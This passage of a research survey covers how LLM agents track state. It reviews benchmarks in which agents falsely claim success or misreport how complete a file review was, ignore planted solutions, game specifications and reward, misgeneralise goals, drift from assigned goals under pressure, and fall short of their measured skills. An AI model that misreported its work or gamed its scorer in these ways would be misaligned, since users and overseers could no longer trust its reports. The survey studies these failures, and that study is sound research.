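Both figures in each cell are shares of all runs. Dividing the usage figure by the discovery figure gives the share of discovered solutions that the agent used, assuming it used only solutions it had found. On Terminal-Bench, this share is 46% for gpt-oss-120b and about 63% for the other two models. The paper's claim that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover therefore fits SWE-Bench and AppWorld well, but on Terminal-Bench it fits only one of these three models.

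Agents were also inconsistent. On 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the planted file at least once in ten attempts, so it could use the file on most tasks but often didn't.

### Did the agents ignore the solution or decline it?

An agent might see the planted solution and leave it alone because using it would be cheating, so a low interaction rate could reflect good behaviour rather than inattention.

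Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read the reasoning of agents that found the solution but didn't use it, covering the three turns after each discovery. They found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. On SWE-Bench and AppWorld, most never mentioned the solution.

On Terminal-Bench, the result for gpt-oss-120b is less clear. The model never mentioned the file in 50.0% of these runs, and in 44.6% it mentioned the file but moved on without giving a reason. Some of these could be silent refusals, since a model's written reasoning may leave out something that affects its choice.

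Renaming the file provides better evidence. When the solution was in a file called README.md, an ordinary name for a project's instructions, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, compared with 37.1% for solution.sh. An agent that hasn't opened README.md can't know that it contains the answer, so it can't be declining the file as illegitimate. The standard Terminal-Bench prompt also told agents to investigate every file they found, so skipping one is hard to defend on principle.

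When the agent first came across solution.sh, the experimenters added a message asking it to consider whether any of its observations were relevant to the task. This reminder also raised the interaction rate, from 37.1% to 53.3%. The rate was 95.0% when the task explicitly told the agent to run the file, but this is weaker evidence that the agent had been inattentive before, because the instruction also gave it permission to run the file.

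On Terminal-Bench, then, inattention explains the results better than scruples. The evidence for inattention is weaker on AppWorld, where the command was openly labelled as the solution and Engländer and colleagues didn't try a neutral label. They show fairly convincingly that the agents didn't suspect a trap, but the agents may still have sensed, without saying so, that the answer was off limits.

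Agents that overlooked the file didn't necessarily fail the working test for dependence. Every action that was acceptable without the solution file is still acceptable when it's there, so A(o) and A(o′) overlap. An agent can ignore solution.sh and solve the task by itself without doing anything wrong, but it can't ignore a closed cabinet in the same way. The low rates on AppWorld therefore don't imply that agents overlook closed cabinets 99% of the time.

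An agent in an embodied task can also have a fact in its context without the fact affecting what it does, and the same method can test for this. An experimenter could add a note to the kitchen record that the sink's water is contaminated, then measure separately whether the agent received the note and whether it stopped washing mugs there. Since the note makes washing at that sink unacceptable, ignoring it would be a clear failure.

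### Whether the agent knows it has finished

An agent that has tracked the state correctly should also be able to tell when to stop. In ALFWorld, the "You won!" message removes the need for that judgement. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark that requires it. They ran 20 models on the same 1,000 episodes in simulated houses based on AI2-THOR.

At each step, the agent receives one picture from its own viewpoint and a text history of up to 20 turns, which includes any thoughts it wrote down but no earlier pictures. It is not told whether an action succeeded. It has between 5 and 40 steps, depending on the task, and must end the episode with a report such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed". A program then compares the report with the simulator's hidden state.

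This produces two scores for each episode:

- W = 1 if the final state s_T satisfies the goal, and 0 otherwise.
- B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent ends with a report that matches s_T, and 0 otherwise.

Averaged over all episodes, W is the share of tasks the agent completed, and B is the share it both completed and correctly reported. The mug task isn't in VIGIL, but it shows how the scores work.

| Final state | Agent's report | W | B | Type of error in the report |
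| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean mug in the cabinet | "success" | 1 | 1 | none |
| clean mug in the cabinet | "fail" | 1 | 0 | false report |
| clean mug in the cabinet | none before the steps run out | 1 | 0 | missing report |
| dirty mug on the table | "success" | 0 | 0 | false report |
| dirty mug on the table | "fail" | 0 | 0 | none |

An honest admission of failure earns the same B as a false claim of success. B therefore measures useful completed work, not honesty.

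The table below gives the results for five models. The last two columns show how often each model submitted any report and how many of the 1,000 episodes ended with a false claim of success.

| Model | W (%) | B (%) | W − B (points) | Episodes with a report (%) | False claims of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 1.3 | 81.6 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 3.3 | 75.1 | 353 |
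| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 4.5 | 89.5 | 302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 4.1 | 92.3 | 650 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 22.5 | 28.3 | 49 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of tasks, but Doubao's B is more than twice as high. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but submitted no report in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around the house until its steps ran out.

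About 49% of Doubao's reports counted towards B, compared with 61% of InternVL's, and Doubao falsely claimed success about seven times as often. Someone who acts on every report without checking therefore has slightly more reason to believe InternVL, though it rarely reports anything. Doubao is the better choice for someone who wants as many finished and confirmed tasks as possible.

### Why a small gap can mislead

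The difference W − B counts only episodes in which the agent reached the goal, so it leaves out what the agent reports when it fails. If an agent completes 100 of 1,000 household tasks and reports "success" every time, W and B are both 10% and the difference is zero, although 900 of the reports are false.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, comes close to this pattern. Its gap is only 4.1 points, but it submitted a report in 91.7% of the episodes in which it had not reached the goal. The gap can't exceed W, which is 25.2% for this model. Judging whether reports are reliable requires the rate of false reports as well as the gap.

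For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. The agent may have misjudged the scene, or it may have used "success" as a standard way to end the episode, and the behaviour looks the same in both cases. Reading the model's picture of the world from its internal activations, a method discussed later, might help to distinguish them.

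Some tasks require the model only to report an object's condition, such as whether a microwave is open, so a model that always answers "success" fails them. One small robotics model, RoboBrain2.5-4B, had the object in view in 94.4% of these episodes but scored zero on B, because it always answered "success" or "fail" instead of "open", "closed", "on" or "off". This shows that it couldn't follow the report format, but not whether it recognised the object's condition.

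### Telling the agent that its path is blocked

Agents might report badly because they waste steps walking into furniture. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two yes-or-no signals after each action, indicating whether the target was too far away to use and whether the path was blocked. Neither signal reveals whether the agent has reached the goal. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

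| Model | W | B | False reports | Missing reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Gemini and Doubao completed many more tasks and reported nearly all of the additional successes. With the signals, Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports and continued for longer, averaging 10.8 steps per episode instead of 6.8. But it replaced few of the false reports with correct ones, and more of its episodes ended without a report.

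InternVL ran into obstacles less often, 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but did not complete more tasks. Its result is therefore little evidence of how it would report if it were better at the tasks. Those 201 unreported episodes in the original runs are better evidence. The agent had already reached the goal in them, so obstacles on the way there can't fully explain why it didn't report.

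### What pictures leave uncertain

Failures in VIGIL, as in the 3D version of ALFWorld, could come from perception or from reasoning, so VIGIL can't show how often an agent with structured input would make the same errors. In one episode, for example, Doubao reports that a closed microwave is open, although the microwave has been in view from the start.

A missing report is ambiguous for the same reason. InternVL may not have detected that a lamp was now on, or it may have detected this but not inferred that the task was over. Because the agent keeps each picture for only one step, it may also have detected a change but not retained it.

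Structured input also tends to include information that VIGIL deliberately withholds. After a successful open(cabinet_1), for example, the record changes to "open": true, which confirms that the action worked. An agent that receives such a record would probably make fewer errors than VIGIL reports, although MIRAGE-Bench suggests that some models would not notice when the field stays the same after a failed action.

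A researcher could run the same 1,000 episodes with object records instead of pictures, keep the required report, and compare the scores. If missing reports almost disappeared, perception would be the likely cause. If they remained, the problem would be connecting the state with the goal.

### False reports from agents that work with text

Poor vision can't explain the errors of agents that use software instead of cameras. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims in failed runs with the recorded state. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. For example, an agent might announce a refund that doesn't appear in the database. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

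The rate was only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could also check the state. That suggests that a second check by the user is a useful safeguard, but the telecom tasks differ in other ways, and Advani doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

On AppWorld, the rate was 75.8%, but this covers only failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work, and only agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. It is therefore not the share of all AppWorld runs that end in a false claim. The models were also much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

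Advani also tested whether other language models could catch these claims by reading the transcript. On tau2-bench, no judge scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false from genuine successes. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. Their AppWorld score of 0.54 is weaker evidence against them, because that test used their estimates of whether the agent had completed the task to separate false claims of success from honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge would give both the same estimate and score 0.5.

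Newer models make false claims too. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files and describe how they had scoped the review. The files fitted within each model's context window, so the task was feasible. A program then searched each run's log for text from every file and counted a file as touched if the log contained even one line that appeared in no other file.

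Even by this lenient standard, agents left out at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they didn't disclose the gap. Together, these misleading reports ranged from 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

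Smyth and colleagues define a false claim by comparing the agent's report with its own log, so they don't need to decide whether the agent intended to mislead. The next section covers deliberate exploitation of a scorer, which is a separate problem. The agents were reviewing files, so the error rates may not transfer to household tasks. But every agent could access the record of its own actions, so the errors can't come from a bad camera or a hidden state.

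The same comparison is easy to make in a simulated kitchen. If the agent reports that it washed the mug and put it away, a program can check the log for a successful wash(mug_1, sink_1) and a successful put(mug_1, cabinet_1). The program should also check that both goal predicates hold in the final state, in case the agent later undid either action.

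## Training by reward and the pursuit of the wrong goal

A program that checks the final state of a simulated kitchen can be used to train an agent as well as test it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, the program scores each attempt (the score is the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires no demonstrations, unlike the GroundAct fine-tuning, in which a small model copied a larger one's successful runs.

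Suppose the agent tries the mug task eight times and succeeds twice. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. A simple algorithm then changes the model's parameters, θ, in this direction:

- Σ_i (R_i − 0.25) ∇_θ log π_θ(τ_i)

R_i is the reward for attempt i, and π_θ(τ_i) is the probability that the model produces the actions in that attempt. The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(τ_i) is the direction of change in θ that increases this probability fastest. The two successes each have a weight of +0.75 and the six failures each have a weight of −0.25, so the update makes the successful sequences more likely and the failed ones less likely.

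Training by reward can improve grounding if success depends on reading the record. Suppose each kitchen has two sinks, only one of them works, and the agent has time to try only one. An agent that always uses the first sink fails in half of the kitchens, but one that reads the "working" field in the record can succeed in all of them, so training favours reading the field. If the first sink works in every training kitchen, both agents earn full reward, and training does not correct the habit of always using the first sink.

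The reward also depends only on the test, so if the earlier scorer that ignores cleanliness deducted a little for each step, it would train the agent to skip the washing.

### Learning to predict the next state

A single reward at the end of an attempt reveals little about what went wrong. An agent that fails a box-pushing puzzle may have misread the grid, misjudged where a push would leave the box, or planned a poor route, and the reward is 0 in each case. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, therefore taught models to describe the current state and predict the next one before training them by reward. They tested this method, called SPA, mainly on text versions of Sokoban (push boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (cross the ice without falling into a hole) and Sudoku.

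On Sokoban, training with reward alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate for a single attempt from 16.3% to 25.6%, but lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed from 47.3% to 34.0%. The model had become better at one kind of solution and lost others. In ALFWorld, both rates rose.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the model is with the text describing the state. They measure familiarity by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely symbols the model is choosing between at each point. A Sokoban square can hold one of seven symbols, so random guessing would give a perplexity of 7, but the model's was 163.9.

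SPA has five steps:

1. A program adds the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the grid.
2. The model plays. At each turn it writes a description of the current state, a plan, a prediction of the next state, and its actions.
3. A program replaces the descriptions and predictions with the true states from the simulator, but keeps the plans and actions.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on these corrected transcripts.
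5. They then train it by reward for 1,000 steps.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The number before the slash is the percentage of single attempts that succeed, and the number after it is the percentage of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.3 / 47.3 | 17.2 / 49.2 | 1.6 / 11.3 |
| Reward only | 25.6 / 34.0 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
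| Coordinates and reward | 52.7 / 53.9 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 72.3 |
| SPA | 59.8 / 69.5 | 70.9 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 94.9 |

The paper's headline gain on Sokoban, from 25.6% to 59.8%, comes from two changes. Adding coordinates to the input, which makes the agent's observations clearer, accounts for 27.1 of the 34.2 points, and learning to predict states adds the other 7.1. On FrozenLake, most of the gain comes from learning to predict states, which adds 43.3 points, while the coordinates add 5.5.

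The content of the predictions matters more than the act of making them. When Chen and colleagues left the model's own descriptions uncorrected, its success rate on Sokoban was 39.2%, lower than with coordinates and reward alone. When they replaced the coordinates with random ones in the same format, training collapsed. SPA therefore needs a simulator that exposes the true state. Even with such a simulator, the model's predictions were correct only 46.6% of the time at the end of reward training, up from 31.9%.

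The model learned mostly about the one world it trained in. After training on Sokoban, it scored 15.9% on FrozenLake, slightly below an untrained model's 17.2%. Chen and colleagues report single runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Agents trained across game worlds

In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned a small Gemini model on many 3D games at once. The model plays from the picture on the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of human players, which Gemini had partly annotated with reasoning and dialogue, and then by reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checks success.

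SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate in the games it had trained on. In Minecraft, which the team had kept out of training, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of tasks across the ten training worlds, and Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. The SIMA Team concludes that competent embodied action doesn't emerge from pretraining on text and images. However, the tasks required models to both understand instructions and control a mouse in real time, so the results provide little evidence about agents that receive a JSON record and reply with a command such as grab(mug_1).

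Commercial games don't usually reveal their internal state, so many of SIMA 2's automatic evaluations check for text on the screen. These evaluations test the observation o, so they share the weakness described earlier for goals about the record. Some are stricter, requiring the text to stay visible for several seconds or limiting how much the agent may do after finishing.

The team also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA, a survival game it hadn't trained on. One Gemini model can set tasks, and another watches each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent's success rate rose from under a quarter to 100%. The scores came from the same kind of model that supplied the rewards, so higher scores could reflect either better play or closer agreement with that model's mistakes. Better evidence comes from a session in which people gave the agent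 instructions. It built a shelter within an hour, getting further than the original SIMA 2 did.

Two successors rely less on reward:

- *NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent that imitates 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, it improved success rates by up to 52% relative to models trained from scratch.
- *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) has a coding agent write new games, along with programs that check success against the game's state. An agent trained on 150.3 hours of scripted play then did better on public benchmarks than agents trained on thousands of hours of human play.

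Generated games provide the variety that makes fixed habits fail, and their checkers can read the true state s.

### One dirty mug, four explanations

A trained agent may leave a dirty mug in the cabinet for any of four reasons. It may have misread the record. It may have satisfied the literal success test in a way the test's author didn't intend (specification gaming). Training may have given it a goal that only coincided with the intended one (goal misgeneralisation). Or it may have started with the right goal and lost it over a long episode (goal drift). The final state is the same in all four cases, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to change something and watch what the agent does next.

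| Explanation | How it could happen | Change to make | Expected behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreading | the agent takes "clean": false to mean that the mug is clean | add the sentence "mug_1 is dirty" | it washes the mug |
| Specification gaming | the scorer ignores cleanliness, and the agent has learned to do only what scores | include cleanliness in the score and tell or retrain the agent | it starts washing, but only where the score requires it |
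| Goal misgeneralisation | in training, every dirty mug was on the table, and the agent learned to wash mugs from the table | put a clean mug on the table and a dirty one on a shelf | it washes the clean mug and not the dirty one |
| Goal drift | the agent washed the first 30 mugs of a long shift and then stopped | show it the same kitchen without the earlier history | it washes the mug |

One changed result in these tests is rarely enough to identify the cause. The sentence about the dirty mug, for example, may also remind a drifting agent of its goal. The causes can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a badly specified goal can then generalise badly too.

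### Specification gaming

A researcher needs two scores to detect an agent gaming its reward, one that the agent is rewarded for and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses both scores in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid worlds from 2017.

| World | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Highest possible hidden reward (approx.) |
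| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 40 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 15 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 | 45 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 | 45 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 | 40 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that models will game a specification without any training on the task, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompts contained the grid and the permitted actions but not the goal. In the Absent Supervisor environment, taking a shortcut reduces the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present. An agent that was gaming the score would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. The models took it in both cases, possibly because they did not know it was forbidden.

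In Boat Race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96. This closed more than half of the gap to the Thinking version, which scored 48.42 without that instruction, so the lack of a stated task accounted for much of the Instruct version's low score. Çağatan and Zhao stress that the Instruct version still scored far below the Thinking version.

The last row shows the opposite mistake. Safe Interruptibility measures whether an agent resists being shut down, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score. Its reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it. An agent can therefore score as safe because it misread the grid, and only its reasoning or a test on a changed grid would reveal this.

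Çağatan and Zhao tested gaming more directly by training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. That reward rose while the hidden reward stayed flat or fell. They found that the models were good enough at the start to find a rewarding routine quickly, and settled into it before discovering the safe alternative. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix this. Someone monitoring only the observed reward would have seen steady progress.

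*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a reward during training from exploiting a flawed task description after deployment. It tests for the second in eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known loopholes into text games so that a program can detect with certainty when an agent uses them, which avoids arguments about whether the agent merely misunderstood.

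### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The standard example is CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still avoided the enemies but ran past the coin to the end. Its skills transferred to the new levels, but it had learned to aim for the end of the level, or something close to that, instead of the coin.

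In the training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end always happened together, so both goals earned the same reward. Varying the levels separates the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of the level, and the trained agent then found coins anywhere in the level. This was surprisingly little variation, although the experimenters already knew which feature to vary.

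*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has an algorithm look for useful levels instead. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward on a level and what the agent gets:

- regret(level) = best possible reward − agent's reward

The agent that runs to the end has a regret of 0 on a level with the coin at the end, and 10 on a level where it misses the coin. Choosing high-regret levels therefore selects those where reaching the end and getting the coin require different behavior. The method can't help if the level generator never moves the coin, or if the reward is wrong.

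Order matters too when training has several stages, as it does for language models. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes, 96 of them with a second target after the first. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the choice as:

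- P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If object A's score is 1 higher than object B's, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others, so the agents had fairly coherent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between. Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Agents also still preferred features of the first target after training on the second, and if the two targets shared a feature, they learned less about the second target's new features.

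These agents were image-processing networks that received no instructions. A language model told to "collect the coin" has information about the goal that the reward doesn't provide, which may protect it from pursuing the wrong goal. But it can also learn to ignore words that make no difference in training. A suitable test would be to place the same language model in the kitchen with the dirty mug on the shelf before and after reinforcement learning.

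### Drift over a long episode

Goal drift can happen without any further training, because the agent's own history becomes part of its prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) gives the agent a goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies it invests in, and later messages push it towards profit. Purchases provide a direct measure of what it pursues:

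- drift = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if this is negative

φ_b is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a run without pressure, and φ_e is the share in the tested run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, drift is 0.2.

When the profit goal was stated plainly, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across four models from 2024. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks even after pursuing the temporary goal for more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps.

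Length alone doesn't seem to cause the drift. Replacing the temporary phase with filler of the same length produced much less drift in nearly all cases. Arike and colleagues suspect that models imitate the pattern of their earlier actions, but most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

Newer models resist the original pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and variants in the fund, and all but GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off mostly continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. Every model took over the same recorded run, so these results may depend on its details.

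In a longer version with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered completely and consistently. Most of the other models recognised the new goal and spent new money accordingly, but kept the stocks they already had. An agent can state the right goal and still act on it only in part. The kitchen equivalent would be an agent that takes over from one that has been storing dirty mugs, and washes every new mug but leaves the dirty ones in the cabinet.

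Scoring drift as a fault presumes that the original instruction should take priority. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, for instance towards pension funds, so some of the drift may reflect a judgement about what the people involved now want. In a hospital simulation by Menon and colleagues, the instruction is to see insured patients first, and an agent that begins to see the sickest first counts as drifting, though few people would call that a failure of alignment. Whether departing from an instruction is a fault depends on who has the authority to change it and whether the instruction was acceptable to begin with.

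According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable, and a check at the end may find it only after much wasted work. The paper trains a second agent to detect and correct drift during the task.

### Inability or lack of pursuit

An agent may also fail to wash a mug because it can't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate inability from lack of pursuit by measuring the skills that a task needs, predicting how well an agent with those skills could do, and comparing the prediction with what it does:

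- GD = (E[R_agent] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_capable] − E[R_random])

E[R_agent] is the agent's average result, and E[R_random] is the average result of random actions. E[R_capable] is the predicted average if the agent fully used its measured skills. A GD of 1 means the agent fully uses those skills, and a GD of 0 means it does no better than random actions.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error. A separate test measures how accurately the agent can estimate a single block's height. A program then simulates thousands of choices with errors of the size seen in that test to obtain E[R_capable].

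Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. A two-block tower can be 14, 16 or 18 cm tall, so random choice gives an average of 16 cm. An agent whose measured accuracy would let it choose the best pair 90% of the time and the second-best pair otherwise has a predicted average of 17.8 cm. If its towers average only 17.2 cm, then GD = (17.2 − 16) / (17.8 − 16) = 0.67. A less accurate agent that is predicted to average 17.0 cm and does so has a GD of 1, although its towers are shorter.

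Everitt and colleagues tested eight models available in spring 2025. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to make it use its skills fully.

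The measure depends on testing all the relevant skills. An agent might be able to read the "clean" field, wash a mug on request and put it away on request, but not combine the three. Its GD would then be low because it lacked an untested skill. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and checked logs to confirm that models nearly always had the right approach. They also note that training may have given models competing aims, such as keeping answers short, and that pursuing these would lower their GD.

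*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a related concern about judging goals from behaviour, since consistent failure may reflect limited ability. The agent it tested was also sensitive to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations.

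In the mug kitchen, a low GD would be evidence against simple inability, but it wouldn't distinguish between gaming, misgeneralisation and drift, since an agent can have every skill it needs in all three cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter would still have to move the mug, change the score or remove the history.

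## Testing interpretation by altering the input

To test how an agent interprets its input, an experimenter can make two versions of the input that differ in a known way, give both to the same agent and compare its actions. One example is moving a mug and watching what the agent does next. This method requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models.

An edit to the form of the input changes none of the facts it describes. The experimenter might rename objects, list them in a different order, rewrite a JSON record as prose, or rotate a grid. The agent should then choose an equivalent action. If cabinet_1 is now called item_7, the equivalent of open(cabinet_1) is open(item_7).

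An edit to the content changes a fact that matters, so that no action is acceptable in both versions, as in the dependence half of the working test. Each kind of edit gives a rate:

- invariance rate = form pairs with equivalent actions / all form pairs
- sensitivity rate = content pairs with an acceptable action in both versions / all content pairs

Sensitivity requires the right action on both inputs in a pair, because a change in action alone proves little. For example, an agent that washes clean mugs and puts dirty ones away changes its action in every pair but is always wrong.

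The same edits work on instructions. Rewording "put the mug in the cabinet" shouldn't affect the agent's actions, but replacing "cabinet" with "sink" should. HEAL makes both kinds of edit by using synonyms and removing objects, but applies them to goals instead of actions.

### One hundred mugs

Suppose that in each of 100 kitchens the agent is holding a dirty mug, the sink works and the cabinet is open. An action is acceptable if it is the first step of a shortest plan for reaching the goal, so the agent has to wash the mug. The form edit rewrites each record as prose. The content edit changes "clean": false to "clean": true, so the agent should now put the mug straight into the cabinet.

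An agent that always washes the mug would get a perfect score on a benchmark with only dirty mugs. It gives equivalent actions in all 100 form pairs, so its invariance rate is 100%, but it also washes all 100 mugs that start clean, so its sensitivity rate is 0%.

A scorer that checks only the final state would accept washing a clean mug, because the mug still ends up in the cabinet. To detect the habit, the experimenter has to count the unnecessary wash as a mistake, which is why the rule about shortest plans is important.

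Other agents in the same kitchens would score as follows.

| Agent | Invariance | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always washes | 100% | 0% |
| washes or puts away at random, with equal chance | about 50% | about 25% |
| washes clean mugs and puts dirty ones away | 100% | 0% |
| reads the "clean" field in JSON, but always washes when it gets prose | 100% | 100% |

The last agent has perfect scores although it can't use the prose version. All the form pairs had a dirty mug, for which its habit happens to be right, and all the content pairs were in JSON. Making four versions of each kitchen, with a dirty and a clean mug in both JSON and prose, fixes this. It gives 200 pairs of each kind, and the agent scores 50% on both tests.

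### Separating an effect from randomness

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may act differently even when its input hasn't changed. Suppose that, given the same record, an agent washes the mug 80% of the time and otherwise puts it away. Two runs will then differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time on average, so the agent's expected invariance rate is 68% even if the edit has no effect.

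The solution is to run each version several times and subtract the disagreement between identical runs. Let p_a be the probability of action a before the edit and q_a the probability of the equivalent action after it:

- disagreement across the edit = 1 − Σ_a p_a q_a
- disagreement between reruns = 1 − Σ_a p_a² before the edit, and 1 − Σ_a q_a² after it
- excess = disagreement across the edit − average rerun disagreement = ½ Σ_a (p_a − q_a)²

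The excess is zero only if the edit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If it lowers the chance of washing from 80% to 50%, the two versions disagree 50% of the time. Reruns disagree 32% of the time before the edit and 50% after it, for an average of 41%, so the excess is 9 percentage points.

Small samples can easily mislead. If the agent washes in eight of ten runs before the edit and five of ten after it, the difference is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 20. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error falls to about 6 points. But repeated runs in one kitchen give information only about that kitchen, so it is often better to use extra runs on new ones.

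### Prose, key-value lists and JSON

In *LLM-BABYBENCH*, Choukrani, Malek and colleagues (2025) built a text version of BabyAI, a set of MiniGrid tasks with instructions such as "go to the red door". They compared three ways to describe the same grid: ordinary sentences, a list of keys and values, and JSON. The key-value list gave the best results, so they used it for the published dataset.

This shows that the form of the input can affect success, but it doesn't provide an invariance rate. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks in each format, it may have solved the same 60 both times, or the two sets may share only 20 tasks. To calculate the invariance rate, a researcher needs the results for each task.

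A change of form can also make training more effective, as the added coordinates did in the SPA experiments on Sokoban.

Choukrani and colleagues gave every model the positions of all the objects, so missing information can't explain the models' failures. In one test, a model reads a list of moves and predicts where the agent will end up and which way it will face. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

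| Model | Easy levels | Very hard levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.0 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (70B) | 97.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 2.8 |

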